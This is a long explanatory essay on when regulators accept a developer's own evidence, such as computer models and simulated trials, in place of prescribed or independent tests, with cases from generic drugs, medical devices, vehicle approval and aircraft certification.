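# When regulators accept a developer's own evidence in place of prescribed or external tests

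## What it means to accept a developer's evidence in place of a test

Much of the evidence regulators use to judge medicines, cars, aircraft and banks comes from the company seeking approval. The rules or the regulator's guidance often name a particular test, but companies sometimes ask to submit something else, such as results from their own laboratory, the output of a computer model or a written argument that the product is safe. A regulator that agrees makes a substitution by accepting internal evidence (anything the applicant produced) where it would otherwise want a prescribed test (the rules set the method and the pass mark) or an external test (someone independent of the company designs or runs it). Companies in many industries have long made such requests, and the developers of the most capable AI models now make them too.

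### A pain gel and a missing trial

One such request concerned a company's plan to sell a generic copy of Voltaren, a gel for arthritic joints whose active ingredient is the painkiller diclofenac. The maker of a generic does not have to prove again that the drug works, but it must show bioequivalence, which means that the active ingredient reaches the place where it acts at the same rate and to the same extent as it does from the original. For most pills, comparing blood levels is enough to show this. With a gel, the drug also travels straight through the skin towards the joint, and blood levels reveal only part of that. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2018) therefore recommended both a blood-level study in healthy volunteers and a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in patients.

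The company ran the first study. In place of the second, it submitted a computer model of diclofenac moving through the layers of the skin into the joint, along with laboratory evidence that the two gels had matching ingredients and structure and released the drug at the same rate. For drugs not meant to enter the bloodstream, US rules say the FDA may accept another scientifically valid method if it expects that method to detect a significant difference between the products. The FDA therefore had to decide whether the model, together with the other evidence, would have detected such a difference between the two gels.

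Tsakalozou, Babiskin and Zhao (2021), three of the agency's scientists, later described the review in *Physiologically-based pharmacokinetic modeling to support bioequivalence and approval of generic products*. The model predicted blood levels tolerably well. Its peak concentrations were 18% to 30% below the measured ones and its total exposure was about 75% above, within the factor of two that the reviewers used as a yardstick (the agency had no formally recognized one). Its predictions for the skin and the joint did not match the published measurements, which were themselves sparse and scattered. The reviewers called the model "partially validated". They then adjusted its parameters against published data, a repair that an applicant cannot count on, until the predictions for local tissue looked reasonable, though the fit for joint fluid stayed poor.

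In 78 virtual volunteers, the refined model predicted that the copy's peak amount of drug in the joint fluid would be 93% of the original's, with an interval of roughly 85% to 103%. Regulators usually look for an interval within 80% to 125%, according to *Model-Integrated Bioequivalence (MIBE) in Generic Drug Research*. The FDA approved the gel on May 16, 2019. This was the first time a model of this type had supported the equivalence finding for a generic.

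That was probably a good decision, given everything else in the file. But the reviewers tuned the model on some of the same measurements they then used to check it, so the check was weaker than one using fresh data.

### Who produced the evidence, and what kind it is

Two questions are separate in this case: who produced the evidence, and whether the evidence is a direct test of the real product, a model of it, or an argument. Describing the case as "the FDA trusted the company" blurs them. (Written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use are called safety cases.) Leaving arguments aside, there are four combinations, since either the company or someone else can produce a direct test or a model. The gel application contained two of them. The company ran a direct test, the blood-level study, as drug companies ordinarily do, and it also produced the skin model.

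Car approval is an example of testing by an outside laboratory. Under the EU's vehicle-approval regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024), the approval authority checks a new type of vehicle through tests performed by designated bodies called "technical services". The UK's list, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Technical Services*, includes TÜV Rheinland, UTAC and HORIBA MIRA. The manufacturer provides a representative vehicle. Where the rules give a range of test conditions, the technical service may choose any value within it, which makes it harder to pass with a car that performs well only at one known setting.

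The remaining combination, a model that the regulator builds itself, is less common. FDA researchers built one to compare flat and three-dimensional breast scans. They generated virtual breasts, some with lesions, then simulated the compression, the X-rays and the reading of the images. The three-dimensional scan performed better than the flat one in nearly every case, and the simulation could produce results within a week. Miguel Lago of the FDA presented the work at a workshop for UK regulators, which Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) wrote up in *Journeys, experiences and best practices on computer modelled and simulated regulatory evidence*.

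Real cases mix these. FDA staff retuned a gel model that a company had built, so the final version was the work of both. The distinction still matters because a regulator can concede one point without conceding the other.

### Why companies ask

Money is the obvious reason to accept a developer's evidence in place of a test. Comparison trials for skin products are expensive and often fail. *Dermal open flow microperfusion for PK-based clinical bioequivalence studies* links these problems, along with the small market for each product, to a shortage of competitors, with fewer than three approved generics for 80% of such products. The cost of the test therefore affects patients as well as companies.

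Another objection is that the prescribed test may not be very good. The patient trial for the gel compares pain scores, and the FDA acknowledges a significant placebo effect for this product in its *Draft Guidance on Diclofenac Sodium* (2026). If patients feel much better after rubbing in a gel with no drug in it, it is hard to tell a good copy from a slightly weak one in a trial. Tsakalozou and colleagues regard such trials as generally the least sensitive way to find differences between formulations. The FDA's 2026 draft now lets a sufficiently similar gel skip the patient trial if it undergoes a set of laboratory measurements plus either a test on donated human skin or the blood-level study. Neither recommended route includes a computer model, although applicants may still propose one.

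Some tests are dangerous, unethical or impossible. Regulators told Redrup Hill and colleagues about devices too risky to try on people or animals, and about patient groups that nobody could test before. Defence scientists use models to extend experimental data to hypothetical situations.

A carmaker whose new technology is incompatible with existing requirements can apply for an exemption under the regulation on EUR-Lex. The exemption releases the company from the old test, but the company must explain the incompatibility and present test results proving at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection. The European Commission must authorize the approval, and until it does, a national authority can grant only a provisional approval, valid in its own territory unless other countries accept it.

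Finally, companies worry about trade secrets. An outside tester may need designs, software or data that a competitor would love to see.

These grounds do not all support the same request. Cost, danger and impossibility are reasons to accept a different kind of evidence, such as a simulation, but not reasons for the company to produce it, since an outside laboratory could do so. Secrecy is a reason to keep the work in-house, but it has no bearing on whether a model is as good as a trial. A company that cites the price of a trial still has to explain why the regulator should accept the company's own simulation without examining it.

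The strongest general argument for the companies is that a prescribed test reflects someone's past guess about what would reveal a problem. The test covers a handful of conditions, while a model can cover thousands, and the people who built the product usually know best where it is likely to break. On this view, insisting on the familiar test when better evidence exists makes nobody safer and delays the product for people who need it.

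### What the regulator cannot see

The company also knows what it tried, what it left out and which results it disliked, while the regulator sees only the submission. Some omissions are innocent, and nothing in the reviewers' account of the gel model suggests bad faith. The applicant calculated some missing values and left others at the software's defaults, with no further justification. It also left out evaporation of the gel after application, which can affect how much drug gets through, even though it had data showing that the two gels dried at comparable rates. The reviewers found these gaps because they had the expertise to look for them.

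Incentives make the gap in knowledge worse. The company gains from approval, while much of the harm from a wrong approval falls on other people. This can lead to outright fraud, but also to selective reporting. Suppose a defective product has a one-in-ten chance of passing a noisy test. A company that runs the test seven times and submits only the best result will have a pass to show slightly more than half the time, even though every number it submits is true.

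The EU regulation on car approvals, on EUR-Lex, makes a type-approval invalid if it turns out to rest on false declarations or falsified results, or if someone withheld data that would have led to a refusal. Member states must have penalties for all of these, and for building vehicles with devices or strategies that make them appear compliant when they are not.

Allowing alternatives to the standard test also creates a selection problem. An applicant who expects to pass the standard test cheaply has little reason to propose another. Those who do propose one include companies with a sound product but an unreasonably expensive test and companies that suspect they would fail, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.

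The regulator also has a strong case for prescribed tests. Someone with no stake in the product chose the test before any results came in, every applicant faces the same one, and reading the result takes comparatively little skill. When the applicant picks the method, reviewers have to work out case by case what might be wrong with it, and the regulator may not have enough specialist staff to do this. Sue Cole of the UK's medicines regulator named the shortage of specialist staff to assess models as a barrier, and in the workshop report by Redrup Hill and colleagues, officials from other sectors described similar gaps.

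Whether a regulator should accept a developer's evidence in place of a test seems to depend mostly on how well the regulator can check that evidence. The gel model would have been a much worse substitute for a trial if nobody at the agency had been able to run it.

### Four terms

Verification means checking that a model's code runs correctly and that its equations are solved correctly. It doesn't compare the model with the real world, so a model can pass and still be wrong about how skin or steel behaves.

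Validation compares the model's outputs with measurements of the real thing. Drug regulators use the word more broadly. In FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an internationally agreed guidance, validation also covers the model's assumptions and structure and the quality of its data. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) makes separate recommendations for medical devices, where companies can now simulate parts of clinical trials.

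The context of use is the specific question that a model or body of evidence is meant to answer, and the conditions under which people may use it. A model's validity can be judged only for a given context of use. The gel model had to show whether two products differed, but did not have to predict the absolute amount of drug accurately. The FDA's reviewers could therefore accept uncertain values for how diclofenac enters the outer skin, because an error there would shift the results for both gels equally. If the question had been what dose is safe, the same error would have mattered a great deal.

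Independence is the loosest of the four. People are independent of a company to the extent that they gain nothing from a favourable result and the company cannot steer or overrule them. It comes in degrees. EU carmakers pay the fees for the approval of their own vehicles, and an approval authority can designate a manufacturer's in-house laboratory to carry out certain approval tests on its behalf. Modellers also use the word in a different sense. When Tsakalozou and colleagues write that the applicant validated its model on an "independent dataset", they mean data that was not used to build the model, though it came from the applicant's own study.

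### The checks around a developer's test

Developer-run testing is normal, and a rule against it would stop most drug approvals, so it is more useful to ask what conditions regulators attach to it. In virtual testing of vehicles, for example, the authority accepts a model that the manufacturer supplies but attaches conditions to nearly every aspect of its use. The conditions are in an annex to *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), cited here in the version that the UK retained.

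The annex allows virtual testing only for listed subjects, which include door latches, wipers, wheel guards and the strength of a bus's superstructure, but not braking or frontal collisions. A physical test must be run to show that its results are comparable with the model's, and a validation report must go to the authority. If the manufacturer later changes the model or the software in a way that could undermine that report, the authority must be told and may require a new validation. The manufacturer must also give the technical service the data and the software, or access to it, so that the service can run the virtual test itself. The service remains bound by confidentiality, which partly addresses the concern about trade secrets.

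Drug regulators want similar access. Under the FDA guidance, companies should submit the data and relevant code behind a model or have them available for review. The agency also recommends that they write down the planned analysis and the criteria for judging it beforehand, which is meant to prevent them from running several analyses and reporting only one.

After approval, EU authorities also take samples from production, at least every three years unless the rules set another interval. The Commission can fine a company up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. The outside testers are themselves assessed on site at least every 30 months.

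These checks catch different failures, so even a long list of them can still miss some. Comparing a model with physical tests will expose errors in its physics, but to find a bad result that someone withheld, an inspector needs the laboratory's records. Fines may deter people from hiding results, but they don't prevent honest mistakes in the code.

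## Simulated clinical trials and how a model is checked before it replaces a test

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 (short for verification and validation), a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. It gives engineers a procedure for finding honest mistakes in a model and deciding how much they matter. The FDA used the standard as the basis for its 2023 guidance on modelling in device submissions. One reason, according to the agency's summary of the guidance, was that companies often submitted models without a clear case for believing them. The guidance has no legal force of its own. It covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms, but not machine learning.

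Under both documents, the amount of checking a model needs depends on the consequences of relying on it if it is wrong. A rough model may be fine for picking which of ten designs to test in the laboratory, but it would need far more checking if it were the only evidence that a heart valve works.

### One implant, nine steps

FDA staff went through the guidance's nine steps at a webinar in January 2024, using the example of a metal implant that might crack after long use. The question and the model's role below come from that webinar, but the numbers are hypothetical and only show the arithmetic.

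The company begins with the question of interest, which must be about the real implant, not the model. The staff asked whether the implant would resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading (squeezing towards its centre) it was likely to undergo, because "Is it safe?" is too broad. The company then defines the model's context of use. The model predicts the stress in the metal, and laboratory fatigue tests show how much repeated stress the metal survives. Dividing the stress it survives by the predicted stress gives a safety factor. If the metal survives 400 megapascals and the model predicts 250, the factor is 1.6.

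In the third step, the company rates the model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the model has in the answer, compared with bench, animal or clinical data. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong answer would cause, however it was reached. For the implant, influence might be medium because the laboratory tests supply half of the safety factor, but a fracture inside a patient could cause serious injury or death, so the model risk might be medium-high. If the company dropped the laboratory tests and relied on simulation alone, the risk would rise even though the software was the same.

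A simulation's influence can differ between questions about the same product. In *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a simulation may fully replace the bench test of how well an artificial heart valve lets blood through, but it only supplements experiments on clotting and damage to blood cells.

The company then chooses the kinds of evidence to gather (step four), sets a target for each (step five) and argues in advance that meeting the targets would be enough (step six). Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, count 23 "credibility factors" in V&V 40 for which a company can set targets. One is the number of physical samples in the validation experiment, which can range from a single implant to a statistically meaningful number. A medium risk would justify a number in between.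 The FDA encourages companies to bring it this plan before any results exist. This is optional, but a company that skips it may learn only after a year of experiments that the reviewers wanted different ones.

In step seven, engineers carry out the work, starting with verification. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) divides verification into two tasks. In code verification, engineers run the software on a simplified problem with a known exact answer. These models divide the metal into small elements, and as the elements get smaller, the result should approach the exact answer at a predictable rate. With a second-order method, halving the element size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code may well have a bug.

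In calculation verification, the engineers model the implant itself, which has no known exact solution, and shrink the elements until the result barely changes. Suppose the predicted stress goes from 240 to 248 to 250 megapascals as they halve the element size twice. The second change is a quarter of the first, as expected, so the remaining numerical error is probably below 1 megapascal.

To validate the model, the company needs real implants. It might squeeze several in a test rig and compare how far they deform with the model's predictions, using measurements that played no part in tuning the model. (The FDA's reviewers could not fully do this with the diclofenac gel.) Suppose the real implants deform 10% more than predicted, and the real stresses are also 10% higher. The engineers must also carry out uncertainty quantification, which means finding out how much the prediction changes if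 the metal is slightly thinner or the load slightly larger. If plausible inputs give stresses from 220 to 290 megapascals, adding 10% to the top of that range gives 319, still well below 400.

Whether a 10% error is acceptable therefore depends on how close the prediction is to the level that causes damage. If the metal had survived only 320 megapascals, the same model with the same error would have been little help in judging whether the metal would fail. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* applies this idea to blood flowing through a channel of varying width. The acceptable gap between simulated and measured shear stress depends on how far the simulated stress is from the level that damages red blood cells.

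The company also has to show that its rig resembles the body closely enough, which V&V 40 treats separately as applicability. A rig might squeeze a straight implant evenly, while a real artery bends. The stress that starts a crack may occur at an inner corner where no gauge fits, so the company measures a related quantity instead. In the last two steps, the company argues again that the model is adequate, this time from actual results, and writes a self-contained report. A model that misses a target can still be adequate if the company can explain why the evidence is sufficient.

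Brent Craven, one of the FDA's modelling specialists, told the webinar that V&V 40 has no quantitative way to rate a model's final credibility, and that much of the work is a "justification exercise". The applicant therefore writes the argument that its own evidence is sufficient.

### From one device to a crowd of virtual patients

In the definition that Pathmanathan and colleagues use, a simulated clinical trial is a study that evaluates a medical intervention on a set of computer models of patients. Some of these virtual patients are modelled on a real person, usually from scans. Others are synthetic, with characteristics that the modellers drew from probability distributions. A trial may also need a model of the doctor who places the device or reads the image, and another that converts an engineering quantity, such as movement of a wire, into an outcome that patients care about.

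Each part can fail separately. For example, an error check may pass on one virtual patient while the same settings give inaccurate results for a patient with unusual anatomy. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the check on every virtual patient. They found no published example of anyone validating a clinician model, or a model of clinical outcomes, on independent data.

The size of these trials is a poor guide to their quality. A well-established method for checking whether metal implants overheat in an MRI scanner uses 15 body models based on 12 people. Medtronic ran 50 million simulations to estimate how often the tiny hooks on a leadless pacemaker would break. Its virtual patients had no anatomy and consisted only of forces acting on the hooks. Both methods may be adequate for their questions. But if the distribution of forces is wrong, 50 million draws from it will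 give a precise but wrong estimate of how often the hooks break.

### Insulin controllers without animal trials

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that decides how much insulin to give. Developers used to test these algorithms on animals before people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal studies. The agency then allowed developers to test an algorithm in humans based on simulation alone. According to the University of Virginia, this cut development time from several years to six months.

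The simulator contained 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each virtual person was a set of numbers used in equations that describe how glucose and insulin enter the blood, move between tissues and disappear. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) reported that the simulator adequately reproduced the glucose swings seen in people with type 1 diabetes during meal challenges, in which volunteers eat and researchers measure their blood glucose.

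The simulator rests on a fairly narrow base of data. When the team built it, they had reliable data on how the parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes. They kept that pattern of variation and shifted some of the averages to represent diabetes, then shifted the averages again to represent adolescents and children (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*).

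The 2008 version also described low blood sugar poorly. This was its most serious weakness, because giving too much insulin, which causes low blood sugar, is the most dangerous mistake an insulin controller can make. The original equations left out the way insulin's effect grows stronger once glucose falls below a certain level, and they left out glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. A 2013 version added both, and the team tested the new modeling of low glucose on data from 32 people with diabetes.

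Even so, the FDA's decision was reasonable, since the question was whether an algorithm was good enough to try on people under study conditions. Human trials followed in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. In *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2022), Cobelli, one of the developers, still put simulation in place of animal trials, with clinical trials after it. A controller that handled low glucose badly could therefore pass the simulator and still fail in human trials before reaching the market.

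By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the 2008 version and 63 journal articles had presented its results. Those figures show that people found it useful, but a count of how often the algorithms that passed it later failed in patients would be a better measure of its accuracy.

### Simulated heart cells and rabbit hearts

Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which can set off a potentially lethal rhythm called torsade de pointes. Companies screen for this risk partly with animal hearts. In *Human In Silico Drug Trials Demonstrate Higher Accuracy than Animal Models*, Passini, Britton and colleagues (2017) tried a simulated screen on 62 drugs and other compounds whose record in patients was already known.

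The researchers started with one model of a human heart-muscle cell and varied nine of its electrical properties between zero and twice the normal strength. They kept the 1,213 versions that behaved like healthy human cells. For each drug, they entered laboratory measurements of how strongly it blocks certain ion channels (the pores that carry the cell's electrical currents), then simulated concentrations up to 100 times the normal maximum. They counted a drug as risky if any of the cells recovered abnormally.

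The screen classified 89% of the drugs correctly. It flagged all 24 with a well-established risk, missed five of the 13 with a possible or conditional risk, and wrongly flagged two of the 25 that counted as safe. The single starting model got only 48% right under the same rule, so using many cells greatly improved accuracy.

The comparison with animals in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a separate study, in which tests on isolated rabbit hearts were right for 75% of 64 drugs. The drug lists differed, so some of the 14-point gap in accuracy may come from one list having easier drugs. Even if both lists were random samples, the 95% interval for the gap would run from under 1 point to about 27. Passini and colleagues also compared simulations directly with rabbit tissue and found broad agreement, but only for 15 compounds and only on electrical measurements. That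 comparison did not cover whether the simulation or the tissue better identified dangerous drugs.

Raising the dose limit in a simulation catches more dangerous drugs but also wrongly flags more safe ones. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology*, a 2026 review, lists several competing signals that researchers use to predict risk, with cut-offs derived from known drugs. With enough signals and cut-offs to choose from, some combination will appear to predict risk well on almost any list of 62 drugs.

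Holmes, Martinez-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative assessment of the usability of electromechanical human-based modelling and simulation*, made a more direct comparison. Researchers from Oxford and the drug company Sanofi simulated how 37 compounds affect the heart's electrical recovery and force of contraction, using compounds for which Sanofi already had results from isolated rabbit hearts. The simulations followed at least the general trend of the experiments for 86% of the compounds. The figure rose to 95% when the team added measurements of two more electrical currents for about a third of the compounds. The team identified those currents while working on the same compounds, so new compounds would be a better test of the improvement.

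A correct model of a human cell should sometimes disagree with results from a rabbit heart, because one of the four channels in the basic simulations differs considerably between rabbits and humans. The 2022 study *Cross clinical-experimental-computational qualification of in silico drug trials* used a more suitable target, which was to predict the risk to people more accurately than the animal experiment now in use. This standard is achievable because the animal test is itself sometimes a poor model of a human being.

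### A simulated trial of breast scans

A human trial is much harder to replace because it measures the outcome in people that every other test tries to predict. VICTRE, the simulated breast-imaging study by the FDA described in the previous section, is a useful test case because its results can be compared with those of an earlier human trial on the same question. That trial supported the approval of a Siemens three-dimensional scan as a replacement for flat mammography. It took about four years and involved 31 radiologists and 326 women, each of whom had both kinds of scan and so was exposed to radiation twice.

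Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) describe a simulated trial in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*. They generated 3,000 synthetic patients, lost 14 to computing errors and put small tumours or clusters of calcium specks into about two-thirds of the rest. They used thirty computer "readers" to assess the images. During development, the team adjusted the lesions until performance on the two-dimensional scans resembled published values. It looked at performance on the three-dimensional scans only after finalising the models, which guarded against tuning the comparison towards a preferred answer.

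Both trials scored the scans by the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a random image with a lesion as more suspicious than a random image without one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three-dimensional scan raised the AUC by 0.043 (standard error 0.017) in the human trial and by 0.059 (standard error 0.006) in the simulation. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two results.

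The simulated and human results fit less well for calcium specks. The simulation showed a gain of 0.027 from the three-dimensional scan, while the human trial showed a loss of 0.047. Badano and colleagues call the pattern consistent because both trials found a bigger benefit for solid masses than for specks. But the two figures for specks differ by about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, more than chance would usually produce. The human trial included only 29 calcified lesions, so its result was too imprecise to establish a real loss.

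The team offered some explanations. The virtual patients never moved, so tiny specks may have looked sharper than they do in practice. The human trial counted any lesion with a calcified finding. The simulation used one shape of mass and one kind of cluster. Its readers knew exactly where to look, whereas a radiologist has to search the image. Any of these differences could favour one scanner over the other.

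The simulation would have led the FDA to the same decision as the human trial on the main question. It took 1.75 years and about a third of the resources, and exposed nobody to radiation. But a company could hardly have relied on it before the human trial, because confidence in the simulation comes largely from its agreement with that trial. Badano and colleagues say that such simulations should complement and minimize human trials, and that their findings do not apply directly to other scanners.

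During the 2024 webinar, someone asked whether a company could seek approval for a device in the highest risk class using models alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team at FDA, said it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". Influence and consequence would both be at or near their maximum. He expected mixtures of real and simulated patients to be easier.

In the gel approval, a model helped replace a trial in patients, but it was used to show that two similar gels behave alike, which is a much smaller claim than that a new treatment works.

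### Why success on known cases may not carry over

A model that fits every past case can still fail on a new one, most obviously because the new case differs from the past ones. A drug might act through an ion channel that nobody measured, or an implant might have a new shape that concentrates stress where earlier shapes did not. More validation of the usual kind may not help, because it would only add cases similar to those already tested.

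A model can also look accurate because its errors cancel. Suppose it overestimates how much insulin reaches the blood and underestimates how strongly the insulin acts. Its glucose curves could look accurate until someone tries a faster insulin, which changes how insulin reaches the blood but not how strongly it acts. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this getting the "right answer for the wrong reason", and warn that it is a danger when modellers check only the final result of a simulated trial. They recommend testing the device model, the patient model and the two together, as well as comparing the simulated group's results with clinical data.

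Virtual patients are also commonly less varied than real ones. If one patient in 200 reacts badly to a device and the virtual group lacks such patients, the simulated trial may get the average right but miss the harm. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that such a group might be suitable for designing a trial but not for replacing one. Too much variety can be more tolerable. Modellers who draw each characteristic independently will create some patients who could not exist, but for a safety question this may only make the test harsher.

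Agreement with clinical data can be weak evidence when there are few data. In one heart study, most of the confidence intervals from 24 virtual patients lay inside those from 17 real ones. Clinical intervals from so few patients are wide, and a mediocre model's intervals might have fallen within them too. A company can also leave out a clinical study that doesn't match its model, which is one reason inspectors examine sponsors' records.

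Regulators mainly address this by accepting a model only for a specific context of use. They also want new validation data and an argument about how much the new case differs from the tested ones. Aviation authorities ask for physical tests to check models against, for similar reasons.

Another approach is to keep a human trial but make it smaller. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a statistical method for doing this, using fractures of heart-device wires as their example. A real trial and a simulated one run side by side. If their results are similar, the simulated patients count as extra participants, up to a limit that the investigators set beforehand. As the results diverge, the simulated patients count for less, and eventually for nothing. The method deliberately treats overprediction and underprediction differently, since a simulation that predicts too many fractures is less worrying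 than one that predicts too few.

This seems the most promising answer, because the weight given to the model depends on how well it matches data from the new device, not from old ones. It works less well for rare harms. If a small real trial and a simulation both show no fractures, they agree perfectly, but both may have missed a problem that affects one patient in a thousand.

### The rules in 2026

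The largest recent changes concern animal testing. In December 2022 Congress removed the requirement for animal tests before human trials of new drugs and listed computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception in preclinical safety testing within three to five years, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target. Draft guidance issued in December 2025 would let developers of some antibodies shorten or drop six-month toxicity studies in monkeys. Antibodies are a sensible place to start because many bind to a human protein that animals have only in a different form. These changes affect the evidence a company needs before human trials, which are still required.

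The M15 guideline covers drug models more generally. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on technical standards. In FDA's version, the assessment starts from the question of interest, the context of use, the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. This closely follows the method engineers developed for devices.

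In January 2025 the FDA issued separate draft guidance for machine learning, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which covers AI models that produce evidence for drug applications. Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025) describes the guidance's seven steps, which again start with the question and the context of use, then move through risk and a plan to judging whether the model is adequate. For devices that combine machine learning with a physical model, FDA staff at the webinar advised companies to separate the two parts as far as possible and to consult the agency early.

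The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has had a guideline on reporting models like the gel's since before M15, and Viceconti and colleagues found that it shares key features with V&V 40. Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues (2021) adapted the device standard to drugs in *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models*. Several of them worked for the EMA or national regulators. Their paper includes a scoring matrix that regulators were then trying out. They argued that the standard of proof should depend on the question and the risk, and be the same for companies and universities. They also complained that developers often make very strong claims based on poor reporting or weak checks.

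The UK government published a strategy in November 2025 for replacing animals in science. One of its aims is to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by at least 35% by 2030. Meeting that target will require assessors who can judge the alternatives, and such assessors are already scarce.

Holmes and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that US and European regulators endorse simulation for judging the risk of dangerous heart rhythms, but that its use in regulatory evaluations remained limited. Companies may hold much of the evidence that would change this. The rabbit results in that study came from Sanofi's own archive, and other companies presumably have similar archives.

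## Aircraft certification and the limits of analysis without new tests

Aircraft makers also have archives of old test results, and whether a company may calculate that a structure is strong enough or has to load a real one depends largely on them. Under the US rules for airliners (Code of Federal Regulations, section 25.307, *Proof of structure*), a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, and otherwise must run tests.

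The rule requires the structure to carry limit load, the highest load that engineers expect in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry ultimate load, which is 50% higher, without failing. The basic intent has been the same since the early 1940s, according to *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer has to show that the structure meets these requirements under every critical loading condition. Testing them all is usually impractical, so much of the evidence for any airliner is analysis. For complex structures, however, the FAA considers finite element models (which divide the structure into small pieces, as in the implant example) reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

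The amount of new testing depends on how new the design is. A structure with unfamiliar materials or an unfamiliar layout normally needs tests to both limit and ultimate load. If the design resembles one that the company has already tested, a few extra tests may be enough. A near-copy may need none. The FAA's example of a near-copy is a heavier version of an existing aircraft, with thicker parts and larger fasteners in the same arrangement. The company proposes which category its design belongs in and saves the most money by calling it a near-copy, so the FAA expects a justification that compares its loads, materials and geometry with those of the tested structure.

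### From a strip of metal to a whole airframe

*Modelling & Simulation* (CM-S-014), a 2020 draft memorandum from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out how companies should validate such models. It describes a pyramid of tests, with many small specimens at the bottom and perhaps one complete aircraft at the top.

Engineers start by breaking many coupons, which are small samples of material, to measure how strong and stiff the material is and how much it varies. They use those values to model a detail such as a bolted joint, predict how the joint will deform and fail, and then test several. If the results match the predictions, the joint model becomes part of a model of a wing panel, where the skin may buckle between its stiffeners or one row of bolts may carry more load than the others. Engineers test panels to check those effects before they model a whole wing.

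This order makes errors easier to find. If the coupons and joints behaved as predicted but the panel did not, the fault probably lies in how the model combines them. A company that tested only the finished wing could miss two errors that cancel out. The pyramid is weakest at the top, where testing a single airframe reveals little about how much wings vary.

EASA wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit them. Predictions are commonly accepted if they are within 5% of the test results for deformation and 10% for strain (local stretching of the material), but EASA does not treat these figures as hard limits.

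Even a full-scale strength test depends on a calculation, because engineers have to work out how much force to apply. If they underestimate the force of a gust, a wing can pass the test and still be too weak in flight. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* therefore requires manufacturers to validate their load calculations with in-flight measurements unless they can show that their methods are reliable.

### Inside and outside the tested range

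A model is most reliable when engineers interpolate, using it for conditions between those they have tested. For a new airliner, the company tests the most severe loads it practically can and uses the validated model for the milder ones. Engineers extrapolate when they use the model beyond the tested conditions, as in EASA's example of a bird hitting a composite structure when the company has validated its model only on metal. Composites start to break in a different way, so the company needs new tests and probably a different model.

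Many requests fall in between. Suppose a manufacturer raises the permitted weight of an approved aircraft, and most of the new loads lie within the old range but a few exceed it. EASA may accept analysis alone or ask for limited tests of particular features. One option is to set a threshold in advance, such as 80% of the maximum allowable strain, and test anything the model predicts will exceed it. A series of small changes can add up to a large one, so EASA says the manufacturer should examine their combined effect.

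This arrangement is circular because the company often uses the model to choose which conditions are the most severe. If the model underrates a dangerous condition, that condition may never be tested. EASA addresses this by using the test results to check the choice of conditions as well as the model's numbers. This helps, but a test of one condition gives only indirect evidence about an untested one.

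Extrapolation can also happen within a single test programme. A panel may deform in proportion to the load up to limit load, exactly as predicted, and then buckle at 120% of that load. The match between prediction and test up to limit load would have given little warning of the buckling.

### A simulated crash in an airline seat

The rules for seats allow a more direct substitution. A company must either show that each type of seat passes dynamic tests, in which a rig subjects the seat and a dummy to a sudden crash-like deceleration, or provide a "rational analysis" based on dynamic tests of a similar seat, according to the rule quoted in the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012). When the FAA proposed such a rule for small aircraft in 1986, it said there were not enough data to let analysis replace the tests, but it worded the rule so that it could accept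 analysis later. It published a procedure for such analysis in 2003 and a revised version, Advisory Circular 20-146A, in 2018.

Under *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), a company first tests a baseline seat. It then builds a model of the seat and the dummy, refines the mesh until the results settle, and compares the model with the test. The main loads on the floor, the belts and the dummy's spine should match within 10%, unless the company and the FAA agreed on a different figure before the programme began. For the head injury criterion, a score calculated from the head's acceleration, the model's result should be within 100 units of the test's. Once the model passes, the company can use it to approve certain changes to the seat without another crash test.

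The procedure also includes a margin for the fact that crash tests vary. The spine load must not exceed 1,500 pounds, but repeated tests of the same cushion typically differ by about 125 pounds either way. The FAA treats this as a standard deviation of roughly 42 pounds. For 95% confidence that the true load is below the limit, the simulated load should be at least 1.645 standard deviations lower:

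1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 pounds

If the model predicted 50 pounds less than the real test measured, the limit for one of the two permitted dummies drops by another 50 pounds, to 1,380. The same reasoning lowers the limit for the head injury score from 1,000 to 890.

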